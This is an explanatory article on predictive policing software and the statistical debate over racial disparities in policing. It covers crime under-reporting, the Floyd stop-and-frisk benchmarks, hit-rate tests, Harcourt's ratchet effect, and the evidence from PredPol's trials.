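# Predictive policing software and the statistical case for policing minority communities

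## What the software predicts and what police records measure

Predictive policing uses statistics and computer models to estimate where crime is likely to occur, or who is likely to commit or suffer it, so that police can act beforehand. The models are trained on past police records. American departments began using forecasting software in about 2011, and forces in Britain, continental Europe and China have used similar tools. Most of the controversy is about race. Critics argue that the records show where officers have already looked for crime, so forecasts based on them give police a statistical reason to keep targeting the same minority neighbourhoods. Supporters answer that crime does cluster in a few places, and that police have always had to guess where to go.

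Police began guessing systematically where crime would occur before they had software to do it. In the 1990s researchers working with the Minneapolis police found that extra patrols reduced crime in "hot spots", small places with a lot of crime. By 2008 about 90% of American law enforcement agencies were doing some form of hot-spot policing, according to a December 2024 report by the US Department of Justice. The department's research arm then paid for models to forecast crime from maps of past crime.

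### Places and people

In 2013 RAND, an American research institute, published *Predictive Policing*, a guide for police departments by Walter Perry and four colleagues. The guide sorts methods by whether they predict places and times with a raised risk of crime, people at risk of offending, people at risk of becoming victims, or the likely perpetrator of a past crime. Jillian Snider noted in the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026) that matching suspects to past crimes is more an aid to detectives than a forecast. The other three kinds of method are either place-based or person-based. Place-based prediction forecasts which small areas will have recorded crime in a coming shift or day. Person-based prediction scores or lists individuals by their estimated risk of committing or suffering a crime.

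A place-based tool produces a map. The law professor Andrew Ferguson described three early designs at a workshop whose proceedings appear in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025). One borrowed from seismology, on the theory that a burglary temporarily makes another nearby more likely. It marked 500-by-500-foot squares for officers to patrol or park in. PredPol, for years one of the largest American vendors, sold a product of this kind. Another design added the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events, and coloured each zone by the type of crime expected there. A third mapped physical features associated with crime, such as petrol stations open late, and proposed changes to the surroundings as well as patrols.

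A person-based tool produces a list of the highest-risk people in a city or patrol zone. Analysts either add up risk factors for people the police already know, or trace links between people who may have a connection to past crimes. Officers may then watch those people more closely or stop their cars. AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic Policing*, an explainer from a German advocacy group, lists visits to homes and workplaces among the consequences. A department could also use the same list to offer job training or a diversion programme. The Department of Justice stresses that existing tools do not prescribe any response, so much of the harm or benefit depends on how people decide to use the list.

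The map can also change what officers may lawfully do. Perry and his colleagues at RAND pointed out that the US Supreme Court accepts a looser standard of reasonable suspicion in "high-crime areas", and that nobody had settled what formally counts as one. A driver inside a prediction box might therefore have less protection from a stop than a driver a few streets away. According to AlgorithmWatch, police in Germany may stop people and check their identity without suspicion in areas the police have designated as crime hot spots.

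The choice of algorithm seems to matter less than one might expect. The RAND team found simple rules of thumb nearly as good as analytic software for some tasks, and the results of a 2016 federal forecasting competition on data from Portland, Oregon, suggested the same. All of the methods extrapolate from past records, so if those records misstate where crime happens, a more sophisticated model will mostly reproduce the error.

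### From a crime to a row in a database

Suppose a family comes home to find the back door forced and a laptop gone. The burglary reaches a forecasting model only if someone reports it to the police, an officer records it as a crime, and an analyst includes that type of record in the data.

Many crimes are missing from police records because the police never learn of them. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), the US government's annual survey of crime victims, estimated that police learned of 40.7% of burglaries, 75% of motor vehicle thefts, about 25% of other household thefts and 48% of violent crimes. Victims who did not go to the police feared reprisal, did not want to get the offender into trouble, thought the police could not or would not do anything, or considered the matter private or too small. The percentages for rarer crimes call for some caution. The share for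 robbery rose from 42% to 73% in a single year, while the share for burglary barely changed. The rise for robbery may be partly due to the survey itself, which drew these figures from about half its usual sample while statisticians tested a new questionnaire.

Willingness to call the police also varies from place to place, partly with how residents view them. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis*, a 2025 paper on crime mapping, reviews research by Kochel, who concluded that residents' belief that the police are just and legitimate affects reporting more than their belief that the police are effective. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a study in which assaults with a Black offender and a Black victim had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing,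 44% against 25% to 33% for the others, so it would be wrong to infer that Black Americans simply report less.

A crime can also enter police records without a call, because an officer saw it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calls these crimes *discovered incidents* and those reported by the public *reported incidents*. Reported incidents can come from anywhere in a city, while discovered incidents come only from places where officers have gone. Across all crimes, victims and witnesses make around 80% of reports and police on the scene make about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

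An officer then has to record the crime, and may not do so if the evidence seems too thin or the person complaining isn't believed. The same 2024 paper gives the example of Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain at all. Akpinar and colleagues mention documented cases of police discouraging victims from filing complaints to keep the figures for serious crime down.

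Even when a crime makes it into police records, the details may be wrong. RAND researchers warned that if a department's data show a surge of burglaries between seven and eight in the morning, that may only be when owners and managers arrive and discover what happened overnight. An analyst must also choose whether to use calls for service, arrests or recorded crimes in the model, and each produces a different map of the same city.

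Crimes missing from a police database are hard to count using the database alone. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a recent attempt to identify gaps by comparing each area's pattern of reports with the patterns in similar areas. The paper cautions that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of how much crime went unrecorded.

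### Burglary and drug possession

Nearly every burglary record begins with a call from the victim or a neighbour. Drug possession has no victim to report it, so police mostly learn of it by searching someone, and the record depends on where officers were and whom they chose to search. The victim survey does not count possession, which is one reason some scholars use public health statistics for an independent estimate.

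The invented figures below show the consequence. The two areas have the same population, the same number of people carrying drugs and the same number of burglaries, but police spend three times as many hours in Area A as in Area B. In both areas, an officer makes one drug arrest per ten hours on patrol, and residents report 41% of burglaries.

| In one month | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 10,000 | 10,000 |
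| Adults carrying drugs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patrol hours | 300 | 100 |
| Drug arrests | 30 | 10 |
| Burglaries | 100 | 100 |
| Burglaries in police records | 41 | 41 |

An analyst with only the arrest figures would conclude that Area A has three times the drug problem of Area B. The burglary records miss many burglaries, but they miss the same share in both areas, so the comparison between the areas is accurate.

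In the drug figures, arrest is a *proxy label*, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters, which is offending. The *base rate* of an outcome is the share of a group that has it. The base rate for carrying drugs is 10% in both areas, but the base rate for arrest is 0.3% in Area A and 0.1% in Area B, and a model trained on arrests can learn only the arrest rates. Suppose that most residents of Area A are Black and most residents of Area B are white. A rule to patrol wherever drug arrests are highest doesn't mention race, but it would put most of the stops and searches on Black residents. Lawyers use the term *disparate impact* when a rule that is neutral on its face burdens one group more than another, regardless of intent. If the extra patrols then produce extra arrests, and those arrests go into the next forecast, the result is a feedback loop.

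PredPol stated that it used neither arrests nor drug offences in its predictions, and Azavea, which created the rival product HunchLab, said that its crime data came from victims' reports. If both statements are accurate, the drug columns of the table do not describe their products. The burglary columns might, but only if people in different areas report burglaries at similar rates, which they often do not.

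Akpinar and colleagues tested how uneven crime reporting affects predictive policing forecasts. They simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a 2014 survey in which the share of victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. They trained one version of a model similar to PredPol's on all the simulated crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each day, they marked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest forecasts as hot spots. With complete data, the model put about the right number of hot spots in each district. With only reported crimes, it gave Usaquén, which had the city's highest victimisation rate and lowest reporting rate, about a fifth of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got a quarter too many. The simulation left out officers' choices, so the skew came entirely from differences in how often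 victims reported crimes. Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate made the district totals more accurate, but the model still often picked the wrong squares.

The simulation covers one city with low reporting rates, and the size of the error will differ elsewhere. But it shows that leaving out arrests does not by itself make the data neutral. It also suggests that the two kinds of error can have opposite effects in the same place. The records for a heavily patrolled neighbourhood whose residents distrust the police could contain too many drug offences and too few burglaries.

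### Where the two sides begin

Criminologists have repeatedly found that a small share of a city's streets accounts for much of its crime, and the case for hot-spot patrol rests on this finding. In *Crime concentrations at micro places* (2024), Weisburd, Zastrow and colleagues reviewed 35 years of such studies and found 47 papers that measured how crime is distributed over very small areas, in cities in many parts of the world. In the median estimate, half of all crime occurred on 4.5% of a city's streets and a quarter on 1.25%.

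These are counts of crime incidents, so the doubts about records apply to them too. But if 4.5% of streets have half the crime, they average about 21 times as much crime per street as the rest. Reporting rates that vary two- or threefold, as they did between Bogotá's districts, could not produce a gap that large if crime were spread evenly. They could easily change which streets fall in the top 4.5%, and the distortion might be much greater for offences that police discover themselves.

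Supporters add that the people who live near the violence are often the ones the police have served worst. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, told the National Academies workshop that more than half of Philadelphia's shooting victims were shot within two blocks of home, and that over 90% of victims were not white. Supporters argue that ignoring crime maps would leave those residents unprotected.

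German criminologists use the term Lüchow-Dannenberg syndrome for the rise in recorded offences that follows when more police are sent to a place. AlgorithmWatch argues that the hot spots in German cities tend to be places where minorities live and work, and that police checks made there without suspicion go back into the data. The size of the effect depends on the offence and on what officers do. More patrols should turn up more drug possession, but they do not by themselves create more burglary victims, and they may deter some burglars. Nor do patrols necessarily produce many arrests. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Pittsburgh in which some 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to four arrests.

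Ratcliffe also argued that the software should be compared with the policing that came before it. "The comparison point is not no policing," he told the workshop. Before algorithms, a sergeant sent extra officers to the areas he thought were prone to crime, with his own biases and no method that anyone could inspect. Critics can accept this and still object, because the records used to train the model partly reflect those sergeants' decisions.

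## Stop-and-search statistics as a justification, 1990s to 2013

Police used crime records to defend the racial pattern of their stops well before software was trained on them. In the late 1990s, New York's police commissioner, Howard Safir, said the people his officers stopped had the same racial makeup as the violent crime suspects victims described. The state's attorney general asked researchers to check this claim. They examined 175,000 stop reports from 1998 and early 1999 and found that officers stopped Black and Hispanic people significantly more often than white people, even after allowing for each group's crime rate in each precinct. The city still made Safir's argument in a federal trial fourteen years later, as Judge Shira Scheindlin recounted in *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al* (2013).

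### Benchmarks in Floyd v. City of New York

American police may briefly detain someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime, a lower standard than an arrest requires, and may frisk the person if they suspect a weapon. New York officers recorded 4.4 million such stops between January 2004 and June 2012. The annual total rose from 314,000 in 2004 to 686,000 in 2011, and Judge Shira Scheindlin found that senior officers had pressed for the increase at regular meetings about crime statistics. About 6% of stops ended in an arrest, another 6% ended in a summons, and the other 88% led to no further action.

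Neither side disputed these counts, or the racial breakdown:

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of city residents, 2010 | 23% | 29% | 33% |
| Share of stops | 52% | 31% | 10% |
| Stops in which officers seized a weapon | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Stops in which officers seized other contraband | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

The first two rows do not prove discrimination, because police make more stops where there is more crime. To prove it, the plaintiffs needed a *benchmark*, an estimate of what the racial mix of stops would have been if officers had ignored race.

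The city's experts, Dennis Smith and Robert Purtell, compared the race of people stopped with the race of suspects in crime reports. Black and Hispanic people made up 87% of those stopped in 2011 and 2012, and about 83% of known suspects. By that standard, there was very little racial disparity to explain. Mayor Michael Bloomberg argued on the same basis that police "disproportionately stop whites too much and minorities too little".

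Jeffrey Fagan of Columbia University, the plaintiffs' expert, analyzed stops using both the racial makeup of each area's residents and its reported crime. He included crime because departments send more officers to high-crime areas, and more officers make more stops. An area's racial makeup still predicted its number of stops better than its crime rate did. Within a given area, officers were also more likely to stop Black and Hispanic people than white people, even in low-crime areas and mostly white ones.

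Scheindlin preferred Fagan's benchmark. She reasoned that if the people stopped had been criminals, they would probably resemble the criminal population. But nearly nine in ten were neither arrested nor given a summons, and officers cited a match with a specific suspect's description in only 13% of stops. She saw no reason why innocent people in a neighbourhood should resemble its criminals more than its residents. Smith objected that a stop might have prevented a crime even if it led to no arrest. The city could not identify any lawful stop that had done so, and an assistant police commissioner testified that the share of stops that prevented a crime might be anywhere from zero to fifty percent.

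The remaining possibility was that law-abiding Black people behave more suspiciously than law-abiding white people. When a lawyer asked Smith whether he believed this, he answered that it was "the evidence from the stop patterns". His answer was circular, because the stops were what he had to justify. Scheindlin called this reasoning a defence of racial profiling.

The suspect data also had large gaps. In 2005 and 2006, the suspect's race was unknown in 70% of complaints. The city's experts later added the race of people who were arrested, but the combined data still covered only about 63% of crimes. Arrest records may also contain the bias under examination. For felony property crimes, which were the basis for a quarter of all stops, the combined data included the suspect's race in only 22% of cases.

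Of the 134 stops Officer Gonzalez recorded, 128 (96%) were of Black or Hispanic people, who made up 93% of suspects and 60% of residents in the precinct. His stops therefore look almost neutral compared with the suspect data but heavily skewed compared with the population. He had ticked "fits description" on 132 of the forms, although none of the stops arose from a victim's report, a radio call or an ongoing investigation. His supervisor said Gonzalez was relying on descriptions such as Black males aged 14 to 19. Scheindlin concluded that stops matched the suspect data because commanders had told officers to stop "the right people", and that this was enough to prove intent, as the law required. She did not object to sending more police to high-crime areas.

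She was less impressed by how officers used the phrase "high-crime area", which can help to justify a stop in court. Officers ticked the box for it on 55% of forms from 2004 to 2009, excluding stops that began with a radio call, and did so at about the same rate whether or not the area had much crime. Stops were 22% more likely to lead to an arrest when the officer left the box blank.

In *Floyd v. City of New York*, Scheindlin held the city liable in August 2013 and appointed a monitor. An appeals court stayed her orders that October, and the city's chief lawyer, Michael Cardozo, asked it to vacate them, but the remedies survived. *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (CUNY ISLG, 2025), a City University of New York study, measured unreported stops and racial disparities as part of the court's continuing remedial process.

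Fagan's benchmark also relies on the assumption that innocent residents of every race spend about the same amount of time in view of police and give officers about as much reason for suspicion. Nobody tested that directly, and the city was right that experts had no agreed benchmark. But Scheindlin also relied on the outcomes of stops. Other things being equal, the odds of an arrest or summons were 8% lower if the person was Black, which suggested that officers had stopped Black people on weaker grounds.

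### Hit rates

That last comparison uses the *hit rate*, the share of stops or searches that find what officers were looking for. The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker's work on lending. If a bank holds minority applicants to a higher standard, those who get loans should repay them more often than white borrowers. Similarly, searches of minority drivers should find contraband less often than searches of white drivers if police require less evidence to search them. Researchers can use this test without estimating who was on the road or how many of them were guilty.

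In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (2001), the economists Knowles, Persico and Todd gave the test a theoretical basis and applied it to police searches on Interstate 95 in Maryland. About 18% of drivers there were Black, but Black drivers made up 80% of those searched by state police in 1995 and most of 1996. The economists wanted to know whether prejudice explained this gap, or whether unprejudiced officers trying to find as many drugs as possible would have searched the same drivers.

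In their model, a driver gains *u* by carrying drugs undetected and loses *j* if police search the car, so carrying stops being worthwhile once the chance of a search exceeds *u*/(*u* + *j*). If the loss is 4, a driver who stands to gain 1 gives up when police search more than one car in five, while a driver who stands to gain 2 gives up only when they search more than one in three. Officers therefore have to search the second kind of driver more often. They weigh the chance of finding drugs against the burden of searching, so they turn to whichever group is more likely to be carrying, and that group carries less in response. This continues until every group is equally likely to be carrying drugs. Search rates can still differ between races at that point, but hit rates differ only if officers find it less burdensome, or more agreeable, to search one race than another, a preference the economists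 defined as prejudice.

In a 1999 version of the paper, Knowles and colleagues reported that searches found drugs on 34% of Black drivers and 32% of white drivers, a difference that chance could easily explain. They concluded that the figures were consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers. The rate for Hispanic drivers was 11%, which implies prejudice under their model, although there were only 97 searches of Hispanic drivers. All the searches took place after civil liberties lawyers sued the state police, so they may not reflect what troopers did before the lawsuit. The economists also cautioned that the result might be different if police cared only about large drug finds.

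The lawyers suing the Maryland police had cited nearly equal hit rates as evidence of discrimination, arguing that if Black and white drivers were equally likely to have drugs, police had no reason to search so many more Black drivers. The economists answered that the rates were equal because police searched Black drivers more often. Even on their reading, an officer who deliberately used race to predict guilt would pass the test. They called this *statistical discrimination* and acknowledged that it could be unfair to innocent drivers, whose chances of being searched would depend on their race.

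Hit rates can also mislead about prejudice. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) gave an example in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Suppose that some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the others a 75% chance, while Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can tell the types apart, and they search everyone whose chance is above 10%. The hit rate is then 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers, so comparing hit rates suggests bias against Black drivers, even though the officers held everyone to the same 10% standard.

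A hit rate averages over everyone police search, while a double standard affects only the people near the cut-off. This problem, which Simoiu and colleagues called infra-marginality, can hide bias or make it appear where there is none. In another of their examples, police search 71% of one group and find contraband 39% of the time, and search 64% of another group and find it 44% of the time. Those figures could arise if officers required a 30% chance of finding contraband to search someone in the first group and a 35% chance in the second, which discriminates against the first group. They could also arise from cut-offs of 30% and 25%, which discriminate against the second. Simoiu and colleagues estimated the cut-offs and the distribution of risk together, using 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, and found that hit rates could mislead in real data too.

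The Maryland model removes the problem by assuming that drivers respond to the risk of a search. Drivers with a 75% chance of carrying drugs would be searched so often that they would stop carrying them, until everyone police searched was equally risky and the average equalled the cut-off. Critics cited by Simoiu and colleagues objected that this requires every driver to know how likely a search is. Dharmapala and Ross, in a follow-up with the same main title, allowed for police often never seeing an offender and for offences of differing severity, and found that the Maryland data could then fit either prejudice against Black men or no prejudice. Persico and Todd, in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, showed that the test still works if officers differ in their prejudices and drivers in their motives. But their version still assumes that drivers respond to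 the risk of a search, and the disagreement is mostly about how closely real drivers do so.

### Estimating the chance of a weapon, stop by stop

A better test would estimate how likely each person was to be guilty, given what the officer could see before the stop. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) tried to do this for New York in *Precinct or Prejudice*. Earlier studies had produced conflicting findings on whether the city's stops showed any racial bias. Goel and colleagues looked only at the roughly 760,000 stops for suspected weapon possession between 2008 and 2012, because in these the officer either found a weapon or did not.

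"Precinct or Prejudice? Understanding Racial Disparities in New York City's Stop-and-Frisk Policy" estimated the chance of finding a weapon in each of about 288,000 stops from 2011 and 2012. Its statistical model was fitted to about 300,000 stops from 2009 and 2010, using the place and time, the person's race, age, sex and build, the officer's stated reasons, and how often officers had found weapons in nearby stops the year before. The average chance was 3%, and the weapon was usually a knife. The chance was below 1% in 43% of all stops, and in 49% of stops of Black people, 34% of stops of Hispanic people and 19% of stops of white people. Officers actually found weapons on 2.5% of the Black people, 3.6% of the Hispanic people and 11% of the white people they stopped.

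Much of the gap was due to location. Across the city, the hit rate for white people was 4.5 times that for Black people, but it was about twice as high on average when Goel and colleagues compared stops in the same precinct and the same kind of place. They then used the model to estimate what the hit rate for stops of Black people would have been if those stopped had been white and the circumstances otherwise identical. The estimate was 3.8%, compared with the actual 2.5%. For Black people stopped in public housing, the hit rate was 1%. Changing their race to white in the model raised the estimate to 1.3%, and moving them from public housing to the street raised it to 2%.

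So officers seem to have set a lower bar for stopping everyone in public housing, where many Black and Hispanic New Yorkers live, and a lower bar for stopping Black people in general. The lower bar in public housing could produce a large disparate impact even if every officer treated neighbours alike. The evidence for a lower bar for Black people is good but incomplete. Officers filled in the forms after the stop, sometimes with stock reasons, and the model doesn't include anything they noticed but left off. The 3.8% figure is also a hit rate, so infra-marginality could account for part of the difference.

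Goel and colleagues found that the 6% of stops with the highest estimated chance of finding a weapon had produced half of all the weapons found. If police had made only those stops, a smaller share of the people they stopped would have been Black or Hispanic. This complicates the case against prediction. However, the model was trained only on people whom officers had already chosen to stop, so officers could use it to decide against a stop but not to reliably pick out new suspects.

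### Harcourt's case against profiling

Bernard Harcourt, a law professor, raised a different objection in *Against Prediction* (2007), arguing that even accurate profiling can increase crime. Police who profile watch one group more and everyone else less, and the effect on total crime depends on how strongly each group responds, which economists call *elasticity*.

Suppose that police profile a group of 1,000 people in a town of 10,000:

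| | Profiled group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Offenders before profiling | 100 (10%) | 450 (5%) | 550 |
| Offenders after profiling | 90 (9%) | 468 (5.2%) | 558 |

Profiling deters 10 people in the first group, but 18 people in the second group start offending because police have shifted their attention away from them. Since the second group is nine times as large, an increase of just over 0.11 percentage points in its offending rate would cancel the gain.

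The police might still think profiling was working. Say they make 1,000 searches and at first spread them evenly over the population, with 100 in the profiled group and 900 among everyone else. They find 10 offenders in the first group and 45 in the second. After profiling, they search 500 people in each group and find 45 offenders in the first and 26 in the second. The overall hit rate has risen from 5.5% to 7.1%, but the town has eight more offenders. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing the book, explained that this can happen if the profiled group's offending changes little in response to policing, for instance because its members have few legal ways to earn a living.

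If the profiled group responds strongly to policing instead, profiling reduces crime. Nobody knew which was true. Harcourt acknowledged in *Against Prediction* that police search data did not measure how much different racial groups offended or how strongly they responded to policing, and he relied on conjectures he considered reasonable. Peter Moskos, another reviewer, found the argument intriguing "but more as theory than as practice".

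Economists have replied that the example counts only against profiling done badly. Police trying to minimise crime would account for deterrence and concentrate on whichever group's offending fell most in response. That is correct in principle, but the police would need to know the elasticities that Harcourt could not find. Knowles and colleagues, whose model assumes that drivers respond to policing, had found that requiring police to ignore race could sometimes make drug enforcement more efficient.

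Harcourt also described a "ratchet effect". Diggit Magazine quotes his definition of it as a "disproportionality that grows over time" between the people who offend and the people the system punishes. If offending in the town stays at 10% in the profiled group and 5% in the other, police who begin with 500 searches in each group find 50 offenders in the first and 25 in the second. If they then divide the next 1,000 searches in proportion to those finds, two-thirds go to the profiled group, which now accounts for 80% of the offenders they catch. If they do the same the following year, it accounts for 89%.

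Economists object that this assumes searches deter nobody and police keep making an obvious mistake. The hit rates in the two groups are 10% and 5% every year, so police have no new reason to shift more searches from one group to the other. But a department that counts arrests without counting searches might not notice that the hit rates haven't changed.

Scheindlin warned that New York risked a "self-perpetuating cycle" if officers singled out Black and Hispanic people from among everyone who looked suspicious. She did not estimate the size of the effect. It would have been weaker where the statistics came from victims' descriptions than where they came from arrests, which the city's experts had used to fill the gaps in their suspect data.

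## PredPol's aftershock model and its trials, 2011 to 2023

PredPol built its forecasts mainly on crimes that victims report. In its first trial, which began in Los Angeles in November 2011, the software used the time and place of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, and no data about who lived nearby. This excluded the arrest figures that had caused so much trouble in New York. Police still needed to know whether the software could predict the next crime scenes better than their own analysts, and whether sending officers there would prevent crime.

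PredPol advertised its method as an adaptation of models for predicting earthquake aftershocks, according to Statewatch, a civil liberties group. Like earthquakes, burglaries seem to be followed by others nearby, partly because offenders tend to look for their next target near the last one.

### From crime reports to boxes on a map

Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), divided each police division into boxes 150 metres (about 500 feet) wide. They estimated the risk in each box with this formula:

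λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in the box at time t.
- μ is the background rate, which reflects how much crime the box has had over the past year.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime in the box, and Σ means adding up the boosts from all of them.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off.
- ω controls how quickly the boost fades. The average delay between a crime and one it sets off is 1/ω days.

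In an invented example, a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1, and crimes happened there 2 and 10 days ago. Each crime at first adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the daily rate. That boost shrinks to about 0.025 after 2 days and about 0.011 after 10. Adding both to the background rate gives a risk of about 0.056 crimes a day. A second box with a background rate of 0.05 and no recent crime ranks lower, even though its background rate is more than twice as high. If no more crimes happen in the first box, the second ranks higher within two days.

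The software has to estimate μ, θ and ω from police records, which don't show which crimes set off others. It uses expectation–maximization, which alternates between guessing which crimes set off others and using those guesses to improve the estimates. If another crime happened today in the example box, the software would give each possible explanation a probability in proportion to its part of the formula. It would assign a 36% chance that the new crime was a background crime, a 44% chance that the crime two days ago set it off, and a 20% chance that the older one did.

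After doing this for every crime, the software updates its estimates. θ becomes the share of all crimes that earlier crimes set off, and 1/ω becomes the average time between a crime and those it set off. Each box's μ becomes its number of background crimes divided by the number of days. The software then divides the credit again using the new values and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

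In Los Angeles the software ran at 4 a.m. every day, using the previous 365 days of reports. It ranked the boxes in each division and mapped the top 20, usually with a separate map for each 12-hour shift. Supervisors printed the maps and handed them out at roll call. They asked officers to "get in the box" whenever they had time, and let them decide what to do there. A box in the top 20 appeared on the map even if its actual risk was low. The formula had no term for police patrols, so it could not distinguish a box that had become safer from one where officers were temporarily keeping crime down.

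### Accuracy against analysts

The Los Angeles police ran the trial in three divisions, Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest, until January 2013. Each day the software and a crime analyst separately produced maps that differed only in where the boxes were. A random draw decided which map officers received, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. In Southwest, Mohler and colleagues measured each map's accuracy on the days when officers had the other one, so that patrols following a map would not prevent the crimes it predicted. Kent Police in England ran a similar comparison in early 2013 without giving officers either map.

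The table shows the share of the targeted crimes that happened inside the boxes:

| | Software | Analyst | Boxes placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The software therefore predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. It also saved work, since the analysts in Los Angeles spent up to two hours a day making their maps and the analyst in Kent spent three to four.

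The analysts may not have been very hard to beat. In Los Angeles they mostly put boxes where crimes had occurred in the past few days, and between 7% and 20% of their boxes were in places that had no crime during the experiment. When Mohler and colleagues drew maps that simply counted the last seven days' crimes, these did about as well as the analysts in all three places. The software used a much longer history of crime. In Southwest, 97% of its boxes were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. This suggests that much of its advantage came from the background rate rather than from aftershocks. A map of each box's total crimes over the past year, which doesn't require an aftershock model, would have been harder to beat.

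### The 7.4% figure

Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols using the software's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. They fitted one line for days when officers had the software's map and another for days when they had the analyst's, each relating the number of crimes in the whole division to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. The 7.4% comes from the first line, not from comparing the two kinds of day. On days with the software's map, every extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4% of the 58 expected without any patrols in the boxes. The researchers projected savings of $17 million a year for the city.

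On days with the analyst's map, the drop was 3.5% at average patrol levels, and chance could easily explain it. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the software doubled the benefit of patrols. Their standard errors imply a drop of about 1% to 14% for the software, and anything from a 4% rise to an 11% drop for the analysts. PredPol founders Brantingham and Mohler, writing with Valasik, later acknowledged that the data were not precise enough to show a greater drop with the software than with the analysts' maps. They did so in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), a paper mainly about the race of people arrested during the trial. Its introduction nevertheless cited the trial as evidence that the software doubled the amount of crime prevented.

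The 7.4% figure is also open to doubt because the random draw decided which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they were not answering calls. A day with more crime produces more calls and leaves less time for the boxes, so crime would tend to look lower on days with more patrols even if the patrols had no effect.

Comparing crime on the two kinds of day directly avoids this difficulty, and the counts published with the trial allow a rough comparison. In Foothill, there were 346 of the targeted crimes on the 62 days with the software's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the daily averages were 8.7 with the software's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. The Southwest counts can't be compared this way because they leave out some shifts unevenly. These numbers don't show a benefit from the software, but they are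 too small to rule out one of a few percent, and a patrol on one day might still have deterred crime on the next.

Of the seven researchers, two were founders of PredPol, three were advisers to it, and two worked for the police forces in the trial. The researchers disclosed the company ties and published enough detail for others to find the weaknesses. Still, it would have been better if independent researchers had repeated the experiment.

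The police forces that kept using the software did not find clearer evidence. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that an internal audit in March 2019 had concluded that the Los Angeles police had too little data to tell whether PredPol had helped to reduce crime. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected LAPD Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) also identified a weakness in the patrol figures. Before police cars had automatic location devices, officers logged their own time in the boxes, as they had during the trial, and anyone who forgot to log out inflated the total.

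Kent Police adopted PredPol across the county in April 2013, after a four-month trial in Medway during which street violence fell by 6%. The BBC's *Kent crime up despite new 'predictive policing' tool* reported that crime in the county then rose, and that some officers didn't understand the £130,000 system or had no time to use it properly. Neither change in crime proves whether the software worked. When the force dropped PredPol in 2018, a superintendent said it had been "challenging" to show whether it had helped police reduce crime, according to the BBC's *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*.

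### Shreveport and Philadelphia

Two other experiments tested different forecasting tools. Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model to estimate the chance of at least one property crime in each 400-foot square over the next month. Unlike PredPol's model, it used juvenile arrests and calls about disorder as well as past crimes. The department matched six districts by crime level and randomly chose three to use the forecasts from June to December 2012. The other three targeted recent clusters of crime, and both groups had overtime money for extra patrols.

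Property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district where police used the forecasts and by about 24 in the comparison districts, compared with the same months of the previous year. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) put the standard error of the 16-crime difference at 53.6. The true effect could therefore range from roughly 120 fewer crimes to 90 more. An experiment of this size could reliably detect only a fall in crime of about 30% or more.

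The experiment also didn't go to plan. Commanders never held the monthly meetings meant to settle tactics, and overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month to about 400. In the first four months, crime in two of the districts fell 35% more than in their matched districts. RAND warned that the extra hours, the tactics or chance might explain the difference, which later disappeared. Officers who looked at new maps said they already knew where the hot spots were.

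A forecast of burglary could lead officers to stop people for something else, which matters for the dispute over race. In Shreveport, officers in the forecast areas looked for people who were breaking local ordinances, playing truant or acting suspiciously, and filled in 786 cards on people they stopped. Analysts then added the locations of recent stops to the daily maps that helped supervisors decide where to send officers next. Supervisors in two of the districts tried not to send officers back to places they had just patrolled, which may have limited the influence of earlier stops on later patrols.

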